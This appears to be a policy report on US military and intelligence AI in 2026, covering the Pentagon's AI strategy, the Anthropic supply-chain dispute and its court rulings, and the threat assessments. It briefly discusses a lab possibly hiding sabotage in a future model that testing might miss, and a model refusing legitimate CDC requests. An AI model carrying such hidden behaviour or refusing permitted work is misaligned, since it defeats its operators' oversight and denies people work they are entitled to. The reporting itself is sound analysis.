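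Replacing a model has also been slow. Early in 2026 the department ordered its staff to stop using Anthropic's products on national security systems. By September, officials expected to have all classified AI work off those products by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). That timeline of about seven months is quick for Pentagon software but slow for a strategy that calls for replacing components "at commercial velocity".

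Progress has been easier to see in administration. New guidance on AI-assisted software development took effect in September, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). A pilot program that will use AI to manage classified and sensitive information followed in October. According to the memo behind it, outdated procedures cause "dysfunction" that endangers the department's mission (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). This is the sort of rebuilding Hegseth had asked for. The department's financial audit now depends on the War Data Platform too, according to *Major changes to Pentagon’s financial auditing strategy hinge on War Data Platform* (Vincent, 2026).

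In November, ten months into the AI-first program, two technology officials gave a mixed account of the results. Mitchell (2026), in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*, reports that Paul Damchik, an adviser to the Army's intelligence chief, thought AI had "really earned its place" in recognizing targets and had lifted a huge burden from human analysts. But he said suppliers had continually overpromised on automated intelligence analysis, which "doesn't exist today". Keith Hardiman, the Air Force's deputy chief information officer, said AI should be seen as augmentation and "not a replacement". Both officials described AI as a tool, based on their own services' experience, and neither gave measurements or discussed what AI might do by 2036.

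Changes at the CDAO have made its work harder to follow. In the Starbase speech, Hegseth named Stanley to lead the office, according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Stanley, an Air Force veteran who came from the private sector, was at least the fourth person to hold the job since March 2024. In November, the office became the Super Intelligence Office on President Trump's orders. It also got a new web address, SI.mil, according to Newsroom America. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that experts urged the Pentagon to publish more about the office, as the CDAO used to do.

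### The argument over testing

The most serious criticism of the strategy is that the department sped up deployment while losing people who could tell whether the systems work. It comes from Kane, who advised Congress and federal agencies on lessons from Afghanistan, and Chaudhry, who works on national security at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. They write that in May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent operational testing office by roughly half and gave it seven days to do it. That office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. The CDAO's Responsible AI staff began writing clearer testing procedures in the spring of 2026, then lost people to buyouts and a return-to-office order.

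The AI strategy came eight months after the cuts at the testing office and added to its work. A conventional weapon may stay much the same for years after its tests, but a language model changes every few months, so a three-month test may cover a version nobody uses any more. Language models are also used for many different tasks, and Kane and Chaudhry point out that their reliability varies greatly by task. On one benchmark, frontier models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions.

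Their military example is Maven, the targeting system US forces used against Iran in 2026. In Army evaluations from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. These figures are old and cover object recognition in images, not the language models the military has since added. Damchik's praise for target recognition may well reflect real improvement, but Kane and Chaudhry complain that nobody outside the program can find out, because the department has no independent way to measure whether the gap has closed. Central Command used the system to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, and at that rate even a low error rate would mean many wrong targets.

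They also recall the Patriot missile batteries that shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq in 2003, killing three aircrew. The Patriot system did one job and had been tested for decades. It ran mostly on automatic, and its crews had learned to trust it.

The department's reply, so far as it has made one, is that testing should continue while people use a system. The innovation memo calls this "continuous test and evaluation", and Hegseth's strategy calls for feedback from operators "within days not years". Michael defended the general approach in GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, saying that "speed defines victory in the AI era". The approach has some merit, because field use turns up problems that laboratories miss and a two-year evaluation is no use for a model that lasts six months.

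However, users are much better at noticing that software is slow or refuses a request than at noticing an error in a confident-sounding answer. Martell made this point about chatbots in 2023. The strategy's performance measures cover use, speed and effect on the mission, but none explicitly counts errors. Usage is an especially poor guide to the software's quality because the Secretary has ordered everyone to log in.

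The Barrier Removal Board can waive rules, but it can't supply the missing testers, train engineers or build test ranges. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) uses drones as a case study and lists eight bottlenecks to the spread of military AI, which include technical problems, culture and industry as well as bureaucracy.

Kane and Chaudhry propose keeping much of Hegseth's speed. They distinguish two checks that are easily confused. For security accreditation, which tests whether software will endanger the network that hosts it, they would make quick, provisional approval the norm, followed by constant monitoring. They would not relax capability evaluation, which tests whether the software does what its supplier claims. They also want Hegseth to make staff, computing power, data and testing a pace-setting project in its own right, with a budget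 and two years to show results.

Kane and Chaudhry say June's presidential order made the imbalance worse by requiring new models within a month. The order's public text sets no such deadline. It calls for frontier models "without delay", and the 30-day figure comes from Hegseth. The order also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard testing methods, and made the director of the National Security Agency responsible for the Pentagon's share. Kane and Chaudhry support that step but doubt it will achieve much until Congress funds it. They wrote in August that the department still hadn't set up the model assessment team that the fiscal 2026 NDAA required by June 1.

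## The 2026 dispute over terms of use for military AI

In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth gave the Pentagon's acquisition chief 180 days, or until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. AI companies normally have usage policies that list what customers may not do with a model. The Department of War memo called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", so under the new clause the law would be the only limit.

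The Pentagon had already made this demand of Anthropic in the fall of 2025, when the two were discussing adding Claude to GenAI.mil. This account comes from *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in one of the two lawsuits that followed. Anthropic's terms for military users already allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but insisted on keeping its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

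Both limits were written terms, and Anthropic had no technical means of stopping military users from breaking them. It also couldn't see what those users typed into Claude Gov. The Pentagon had accepted the limits for about two years, and during that time it gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

### From negotiation to blacklist

Between December 2025 and early March 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI changes what is possible in surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

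Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. By Anthropic's account, which the government didn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said the department had many other suppliers, and none would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a company from sensitive systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

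Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that relied on it. "We don't need it, we don't want it," he wrote. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company doing business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

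Michael wrote the four-page risk analysis on March 2, one business day after Hegseth's announcement, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest contract draft.

### Two laws, two courts

The Pentagon used two laws against Anthropic, section 3252 of the defense code and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains. Anthropic challenged both designations on March 9. It challenged the section 3252 designation in a federal district court in California, but had to challenge the other in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

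| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | California district court | Temporarily blocked Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the section 3252 designation |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act |
| August 27 | California district court | Ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the designation under the 2018 act, 2 to 1 |

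In California, Judge Rita Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She cited Michael's analysis that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by acting on the accusations without first giving the company a chance to answer them.

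Lin then considered whether Anthropic fit the legal definition. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she read it as aimed at covert acts, which are very different from openly arguing over a contract. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to forbid military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The department's rules also required a risk assessment from the Under Secretary for Intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

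The government's technical argument changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. Anthropic replied that a model doesn't change once it is installed on a military system, and that the company can't access it there. To change it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department tests before approving. The government offered no evidence against this and narrowed its argument to the risk that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version.

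The narrower worry is harder to dismiss, because testers can try only the situations they think of, and a model trained to misbehave in rare circumstances might pass. But the same is true of every other lab's models, and the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than they were. The department also decides when to install a new version, so it could have kept the models it had already tested and refused later ones. Lin found no sign that it had considered any milder measure.

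The judges in Washington gave the department's judgment much more weight. In April they refused to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military gets "vital AI technology" during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing.

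Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote the September opinion upholding the designation. He found that the department had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to prevent it from performing functions the department considered authorized (Huamani, AP, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). He also found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

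The two rulings concern different laws, so both can stand, but they rest on opposite views of the same evidence. Katsas saw Anthropic's firm position on two uses as a reason to fear that the company might build that position into the model. Lin saw no basis for inferring secret sabotage from an open refusal, especially as the government hadn't identified any attempt to interfere with its operations. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include large technology companies, had supported Anthropic in court. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the September ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand.

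In practice, the department may keep Claude off its systems and out of its contractors' military work. Lin ruled against the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that contractors drop all other business with Anthropic. The government had appealed her March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. It argued that the September ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). By November 20, the court had not announced a decision and the two sides had not announced a settlement. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably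 agree to rehear the case. Morse bases this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings favoring the executive, which is a small sample.

### What the other labs accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the time Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic. Lin's judgment describes the agreement's terms only through a leaked memo that Amodei sent to employees on February 27. In it, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on "safety theater" and accused both of lying about these issues. The memo is poor evidence of what OpenAI signed, because Amodei was writing about a competitor during a crisis at his own company.

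A safety layer could restrict the military more than Anthropic's terms did. If the layer is software that refuses certain requests, it works even when the user has not read the contract, whereas Anthropic's limits depended on the Pentagon complying with them. How much the layer restricts the military depends on who can change it and whether the Pentagon can order OpenAI to remove it for lawful uses.

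Google and xAI probably accepted something close to the clause allowing all lawful uses. The department told Anthropic it had to allow all lawful uses to join GenAI.mil, and Google's Gemini was on the platform by December 2025. Grok and ChatGPT joined in August 2026, after Hegseth's July deadline for putting the clause into contracts. Hegseth also told Amodei that the other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. None of this shows the exact wording, and negotiators can put substantial terms in definitions and annexes. After suing for the four labs' contract records, The Intercept described an "intimate relationship" between the military and all four (Biddle 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

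### The case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument is that the people who set rules for the use of force should be accountable for it. Voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can replace the head of an AI company. If each supplier added its own rules, a commander using models from four suppliers would have to follow four sets of rules written by people with no responsibility for the outcome.

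The problem is worse in borderline cases, such as a ship under missile attack whose crew may need software that picks targets faster than anyone could approve them. Whether that counts as lethal autonomous warfare depends on how one reads the contract. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in a December meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but even a rare phone call would be unacceptable in combat.

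A supplier's restrictions can also block legitimate work by accident. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and the Pentagon was using a different version, but soldiers may not have time to wait for a fix. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" created when a supplier keeps this kind of control (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

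Anthropic's case on weapons is that it knows how its models fail and doesn't want to sell them for a use it expects to go wrong, much as an engine maker might refuse to certify an engine above a certain altitude. Amodei told Michael in January that the proposed limits came from understanding the models, not from second-guessing military operations.

On surveillance, Anthropic instead worries that AI will work too well. Avril Haines gave senators a similar warning about personal data in 2024. An agency might legally buy millions of location records, too many to study by hand, and use a capable model to follow a great many people at once without breaking any law written for human analysts. An "any lawful use" term offers little protection against practices the law doesn't address, and the department's lawyers would usually be the first to decide which uses are lawful.

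One answer to Anthropic is that Congress should close gaps in surveillance law, because a contract protects people only from the company's own product, and the Pentagon can buy a competitor's model, as it did. Anthropic could reply that it should be free to decline the work until Congress acts. Even Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business, although Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude. Lin accepted that the department could choose any supplier. The Pentagon's case for the clause is therefore much stronger than its case for the designation. It could have ended the contract, with Anthropic's help, and insisted on the clause with its other suppliers.

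As AI improves, the objection to autonomous weapons weakens because models become more reliable, but the objection to mass surveillance grows stronger because analyzing everyone's data becomes cheaper. The clause doesn't distinguish between the two uses. Combined with the 30-day rule for new models, it permits the use of systems before anyone knows what they can do.

### A replaceable tool or a strategic asset

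Officials treated Claude as both replaceable and essential, sometimes in the same meeting. On February 24, Hegseth told Amodei that there were many other suppliers, but also threatened to compel Anthropic to keep supplying Claude. Three days later, in the post that banned the company, he wrote that the department "must have full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose.

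A government may need time to replace a supplier it considers dangerous, so the six-month phase-out isn't by itself a contradiction. US forces reportedly used Claude in operations against Iran that began the same month, and removing it overnight could have put those forces at risk. But continued use is hard to reconcile with Michael's warning that Anthropic might sabotage Claude during an operation, because six more months of use would have been reckless if he had thought sabotage likely. Trump's post also threatened criminal consequences if Anthropic wasn't helpful during the phase-out, which suggests he knew the government still depended on the company.

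The department's eventual replacement of Claude supports the view of Claude as a tool. Michael told reporters, including Vincent, that about 90% of the department's classified work had moved to other models by September 10, and that the Maven targeting system had switched months earlier. The department missed its end-of-August target because Claude was built into several systems, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean account of BBC reporting. By early October, the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change hadn't hampered operations (Belfiore (2026), in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*).

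Both men had reason to play down any loss, since Michael had handled the dispute and Palantir supplies Maven. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster, but he gave no test results. An official who spoke to Vincent anonymously said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with Claude. The official blamed the systems more than the models, because GenAI.mil was not connected to email and did not let this user build agents. If the official is right, the choice among leading models mattered less than what the department let the models do.

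Michael also said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whoever made it, because the leading lab could change "every month" or "maybe every week". In his view, the military needs frontier AI, but not from any particular lab. This resolves much of the apparent contradiction and fits the reading of fast but open-ended progress. Officials expected models to keep improving quickly and assumed that several companies would stay close enough to the front to replace one another.

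That assumption would be risky if one lab pulled far ahead, for example by using AI to speed up its own research. Within weeks of the designation, the government was discussing access to Anthropic's new Mythos model, though mainly for cybersecurity. In the statements quoted in Lin's judgment, Trump, Hegseth and Michael talk about authority, loyalty and the models of early 2026. None of them mentions AGI or a future level of ability. Officials came closest to treating a lab as indispensable to the country when they threatened to use the Defense Production Act, but Hegseth chose the blacklist instead.

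## Intelligence assessments of AI in 2025 and 2026

The US intelligence agencies published their 2026 Annual Threat Assessment on March 18, two weeks after the Pentagon formally notified Anthropic that it was a supply chain risk. The assessment gave AI its own section, called it "a defining technology for the 21st century" and said that humans must keep control of it. The 2025 assessment had discussed AI only as something China and Russia were using. Part of this difference comes from how the agencies organized the two documents. The 2026 assessment still does not forecast what AI will be able to do.

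### What changed in a year

The U.S. Intelligence Community organized its March 2025 assessment "by actor or perpetrator", starting with drug cartels and terrorists, followed by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The assessment has no chapter on technology, so AI could appear only in the discussion of a particular actor. It is mentioned on four pages, all in the chapters on China and Russia.

In 2026 the agencies followed the priorities of President Trump's National Security Strategy, according to Director Tulsi Gabbard's written statement to the Senate (ODNI 2026). The assessment's new layout is organized partly by type of threat and includes a chapter on AI and quantum computing called "Technological Challenges", with about 360 words on AI.

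| Subject | March 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | None | Technology that lets machines "simulate" human learning, problem solving, creativity and autonomy |
| China's goal | To be the "most influential AI power by 2030" | To be "the global AI leader by 2030" |
| AI in war | Russian anti-drone equipment; Chinese "intelligent weapons" | Targeting and faster decisions in "recent conflicts" |
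| Advanced chips | For cryptocurrency mining and phones | For training the largest AI models |
| AI and disinformation | Chinese AI-generated news anchors; Russian deepfakes | Not mentioned |
| Human control | Not mentioned | "Essential" |

In 2025 the agencies wrote that China's military probably planned to use large language models to create fake news, imitate personas and "enable attack networks". The last phrase could mean hacking, but networks of fake accounts would fit the rest of the list better. The agencies also reported a "boom" in Chinese generative AI but did not name DeepSeek, the Chinese company that had released its R1 model two months earlier. The threat intelligence company Recorded Future (2025) called R1 a key milestone in China's drive for AI leadership.

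The row on chips shows a change in the agencies' understanding. In 2025 they discussed at length China's trouble making advanced chips but did not connect it to AI. In 2026 they explained that such chips let companies train models at speeds and scales "that might otherwise be impossible", which makes the supply of chips part of the contest over AI.

AI had become far more prominent, as Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) says, but the headline overstates the change. The agencies did not include AI among their top concerns for the US homeland, which were organized crime, drugs, migration, Islamist terrorism, competition among major powers, and weapons of mass destruction.

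### How large a change the agencies described

The AI section of the U.S. Intelligence Community's 2026 assessment states that the use of AI for targeting in recent conflicts marked "a significant shift in the nature of modern warfare", but it does not identify the conflicts or the forces involved. On its face, this is a bigger claim than Hegseth's prediction about the "character" of military affairs, since military writers usually treat the nature of war as permanent.

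Three pages later, though, the agencies wrote that the "fundamental principles of warfare are unchanged". The two statements are compatible, since principles such as surprise and concentration of force also survived the invention of the tank. But together they suggest that the agencies saw AI as a major military invention of a familiar kind. Their account of future battlefields is mostly about cheap drones, mass production and fighting in cities. It mentions AI once, saying that AI combined with drones and commercial satellite images can help many militaries find and hit targets in real time.

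The agencies wrote that generative AI had sparked global interest "that shows no signs of slowing". The phrase describes interest in AI, though it is easy to misread as a claim about AI's abilities. The agencies' boldest claim about those abilities was that AI lets intelligence analysts "generate novel ideas and insights on complex national security issues". If so, AI can presumably also give new ideas to foreign weapons designers, and the agencies did write that AI could aid weapons design.

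### Human control

The three previous assessments contain no comparable statements on control. The agencies wrote that uses such as targeting, weapons design and intelligence analysis carry risks, and that people must reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" through careful engineering "before they are broadly deployed". Two months earlier, Hegseth's strategy had prioritized speed and called "imperfect alignment" the smaller risk. The agencies' statement is closer to the argument Dario Amodei of Anthropic had made to the Pentagon about autonomous weapons. However, the assessment isn't binding, so the agencies could write this without affecting the Pentagon's plans.

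The risk of autonomy they had in mind may have been a malfunction, such as an unsupervised drone attacking the wrong vehicle, or a loss of control in the full sense.

Gabbard's statement to the Senate comes closer to describing loss of control. She said humans must remain in control of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people", which describes machines doing harm, not only people misusing them. But her words would also fit a swarm of Chinese drones that chose its own targets while doing exactly what Beijing wanted.

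She also said that widespread use of AI poses risks "even if China does completely overtake the U.S." "Does" may be a mistake for "does not", which would make more sense. Either way, she thought some of the danger came from AI's wide use and would exist whichever country was ahead.

### What disappeared

Disinformation was the main worry about AI at the 2024 hearing. CIA director William Burns told senators that groups in the Arabian Peninsula had used AI to make videos meant to inspire lone attackers. The 2025 assessment still covered AI-generated propaganda from China and Russia. The 2026 assessment did not, although the agencies still listed disinformation among Russia's tools.

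Defense One criticized the omission and linked it to the Trump administration's wider retreat from work on disinformation. That explanation has good support. In August 2025 Gabbard announced she was winding down ODNI's Foreign Malign Influence Center, which tracked foreign propaganda. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the reorganization called the center redundant and said officials had used it to justify censorship. The missing passages therefore probably reflect a political dispute about disinformation and are poor evidence of what the agencies thought about AI.

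More importantly, the agencies don't mention AI in the 2026 chapters on cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, even where they discuss synthetic biology and ransomware groups that have moved to faster attacks. In the technology chapter, they say only that AI could influence cyber operations. In 2024 they had warned of AI-generated computer viruses and new chemical weapons.

Gabbard said more in person. She said AI would probably "accelerate the threats in the cyber domain", and gave the example of an August 2025 operation in which hackers used an AI tool to extort governments, hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions. Defense One calls the operation "China-run", but Gabbard's written statement doesn't say who was behind it. In this example, AI sped up a crime that people chose to commit, much like the "force multiplier" Christopher Wray described in 2024.

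In *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, Montgomery and Yang (2026), analysts at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, complained that the agencies had hedged on the most pressing threats, including current cyber operations. But they approved of the technology chapter because it treated AI and quantum computing as force multipliers.

### Does the one-year focus explain the silence?

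In 2025 and 2026, the only date the agencies gave for AI was 2030, and it almost certainly came from the Chinese government. Recorded Future traces China's pursuit of AI leadership to a plan the government adopted in 2017. The date refers to China's rank among nations, so it doesn't indicate how capable AI will be. A country could lead in AI in 2030 whether the best AI was slightly better than today's or could do most human work.

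The main defense for leaving out AGI is that, in the introduction to both assessments, the agencies say they focus on threats "primarily during the next year". If they had followed that rule strictly in 2026, the omission would mean only that they did not expect AGI to be a serious threat before about March 2027.

But they looked past the coming year whenever a subject seemed to call for it. Besides the forecast of 16,000 missiles by 2035, the 2026 text contains several other long-range judgments:

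- Armed conflict may threaten US interests "through the end of the decade".
- China, Russia and North Korea will almost certainly keep improving their missiles and anti-satellite weapons over the next five years.
- Rivals will probably look for ways to defeat larger American satellite networks "during the coming decade".
- Before the 2026 war, Iran had space rockets from which it could have developed a usable intercontinental missile by 2035.

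These are the agencies' own judgments, unlike China's 2030 goal. The introduction also allows for them, because it covers threats where early attention "may help head off greater threats in the future". Anyone who thought AGI was likely within ten years could have included it on those grounds. The one-year focus can explain brief coverage of AGI, but not its complete absence.

A better defense is that the agencies had less evidence for projecting AGI than for projecting missile programs. AGI development has no equivalent of a test flight to show how close a lab is, so the agencies might reasonably have decided that any date they gave would be a guess.

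US intelligence agencies faced a similar problem with quantum computing. They named the machine that would matter, a "cryptographically relevant quantum computer", meaning one powerful enough to break the encryption that protects banking, medical and government data. They noted that no country had built one and described what would happen if one did. They called the timing "unclear" and listed the obstacles, such as scaling up the hardware and developing better software. They could have written about AGI in the same way, without giving a date.

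AGI lacks the clear definition that a codebreaking computer has, but the agencies could have avoided that problem by choosing a narrower threshold, such as an AI that can break into well-defended networks without human help. The quantum threat has also, in a sense, already begun, because an enemy can copy encrypted files now and read them years later. The agencies made stronger claims for quantum computing than for AI, writing that it would give the countries that developed it early "an extraordinary technological advantage" and might "revolutionize" problem solving. Quantum computing thus replaced biotechnology, which in 2024 had been the technology with more sweeping predicted effects than AI.

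### The end of *Global Trends*

Until 2025, the agencies published long-range forecasts separately in *Global Trends*. They began the series in 1997 and produced a new edition every four or five years, each looking 15 to 20 years ahead, according to The National Interest's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*. The 2021 edition, *Global Trends 2040*, discussed both AGI and "runaway AI". Staff had already drafted the next edition.

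In August 2025 Gabbard canceled the draft and eliminated the Strategic Futures Group, the team within the National Intelligence Council that wrote the series. ODNI said her staff had found that the draft violated professional standards of analysis and promoted a political agenda, which it said "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities". A conflict with a president's priorities wouldn't in itself show that the analysis was bad. ODNI gave no example of a violation in its announcement and has not published the draft, so outsiders can't check the claim.

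The argument that followed was about climate change. Former officials said the draft's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that the series had ever had a political agenda. Both accounts are in Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, which draws on The New York Times. Nothing in either account suggests that AI played a part in the decision. Still, the agencies would have had good reason to say more about AGI in a successor to the 2021 edition written after the release of ChatGPT, and that report might have become their fullest public discussion of the subject.

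The same reorganization led the agencies to focus more on the near term in other areas. Gabbard told IARPA, their advanced research agency, to work on "near-term gaps and problems" instead of long-term concepts that might never be useful. She also planned to shrink ODNI by nearly half. Further cuts followed in June 2026, when an acting director removed about 50 people in less than a week (DiMolfetta, 2026, *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup*).

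### Who makes long-range AI forecasts now

ODNI did not name a successor to the Strategic Futures Group in its announcement. The National Intelligence Council remained in place and worked with the agencies on the 2026 assessment, and its analysts may well forecast AI in classified papers. The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee is the closest thing to a public, official long-range forecaster, but it is temporary and has no seat for the CIA or ODNI.

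Congress hasn't acted to fill the gap in the intelligence agencies. The Senate's intelligence bill for fiscal 2027 has 11 sections on AI, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Most deal with how the agencies use AI now. For example, the agencies would have to review AI's role in lethal targeting and tell Congress about any novel use of AI before deploying it.

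Two of the sections concern longer-term questions. One would have IARPA study how the agencies' own use of AI could contribute to accidental escalation of a conflict, and the other what might happen when an enemy's AI systems interact with American ones. Both studies would be useful preparation for much more capable AI, and both would move IARPA back toward the kind of research that Gabbard had told it to avoid. No section would require a forecast of how capable AI will become.

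People outside government are doing some of this work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, published in July 2026, asked foreign policy experts to predict how frontier AI would affect the world order by 2035. Recorded Future estimated in 2025 that Chinese models were three to six months behind American ones, and warned that new algorithms or AI agents could shift the balance before 2030. Such forecasts can be good, but the forecasters can't see what the agencies collect in secret about Chinese laboratories.

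A new administration would struggle to bring *Global Trends* back quickly. Staff worked on each edition for months under the outgoing president, and it usually appeared soon after the new president took office. In October 2026 Jay Clayton, by then Director of National Intelligence, also took over the White House's AI portfolio, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The intelligence agencies may pay more attention to AI as a result, but the official who oversees their judgments about AI now also helps make policies that an unwelcome forecast could undermine.

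### The five tests, and the series since 2023

Neither assessment passes the capability test or the date test. The 2026 definition includes comprehension and creativity, but only as things that AI already simulates, and the 2030 goal is about China's standing in the world. The commitment test hardly applies, as with the earlier assessments.

The 2025 text gets no credit on a break in the trend. The 2026 text gets the same partial credit as the 2024 one because AI that helps design weapons could speed up progress in other fields. The "significant shift" in warfare doesn't add to this credit because the agencies were describing something that had already happened. The 2026 text also gets partial credit on control because it treats autonomy as a risk, while the earlier assessments get none.

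The 2025 assessment is best read as predicting incremental progress. It predicts that AI will improve existing propaganda, surveillance and weapons, and a typical claim is that AI will "further hone Russian tactics". The 2026 assessment fits fast but open-ended progress, because the agencies expected "broad new capabilities during the coming years" without describing them. Neither assessment expresses doubt about AGI.

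The series' coverage of AI grew from two mentions in 2023 to a large presence in 2024, shrank to the China and Russia chapters in 2025, and expanded to its own section in 2026. Expectations of transformation didn't grow steadily either. The agencies became less willing to predict surprises, and their earlier prediction of breakthroughs from converging technologies does not appear in 2025 or 2026. One likely reason is that by 2026 they had real cases to report, such as wartime targeting and AI-assisted extortion, while in 2023 they had almost none.

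## Official responses to the more capable models of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company would not release it to the public. Anthropic gave access to about 40 organizations, most of which used the model to look for security flaws in their own systems. A month earlier, the US intelligence agencies had published a threat assessment whose chapter on cyberattacks didn't mention AI.

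### Who got the model

The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, was among the 40, according to two unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). One source said that others in the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, were also using Mythos, Anthropic's newest model. Meanwhile, the Pentagon, which had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, was arguing in court that the company's products were dangerous.

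In June, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relayed a report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA. If so, people at the agency can't have been very worried about sabotage by Anthropic.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks, still lacked Mythos in late April, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that the agency got full access in about the second week of June but no clear White House guidance. Other agencies were also clamoring for new AI tools, according to Kelley and DiMolfetta's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (2026). By June 24, parts of the NSA had lost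 access to the successor model, Mythos 5, after the White House imposed limits, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*.

### What serving officials said

Rudd (2026) wrote in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, prepared for a Senate hearing on April 28, that AI "holds the potential to change the character of war". General Rudd leads the NSA and Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in cyberspace. Hegseth had used almost the same phrase in January, but as a firm prediction. Rudd's passage on AI covers pilot projects, data and a five-year roadmap for bringing AI into cyber missions. It doesn't mention Mythos or AGI, though he had good reason not to discuss the NSA's tools in public.

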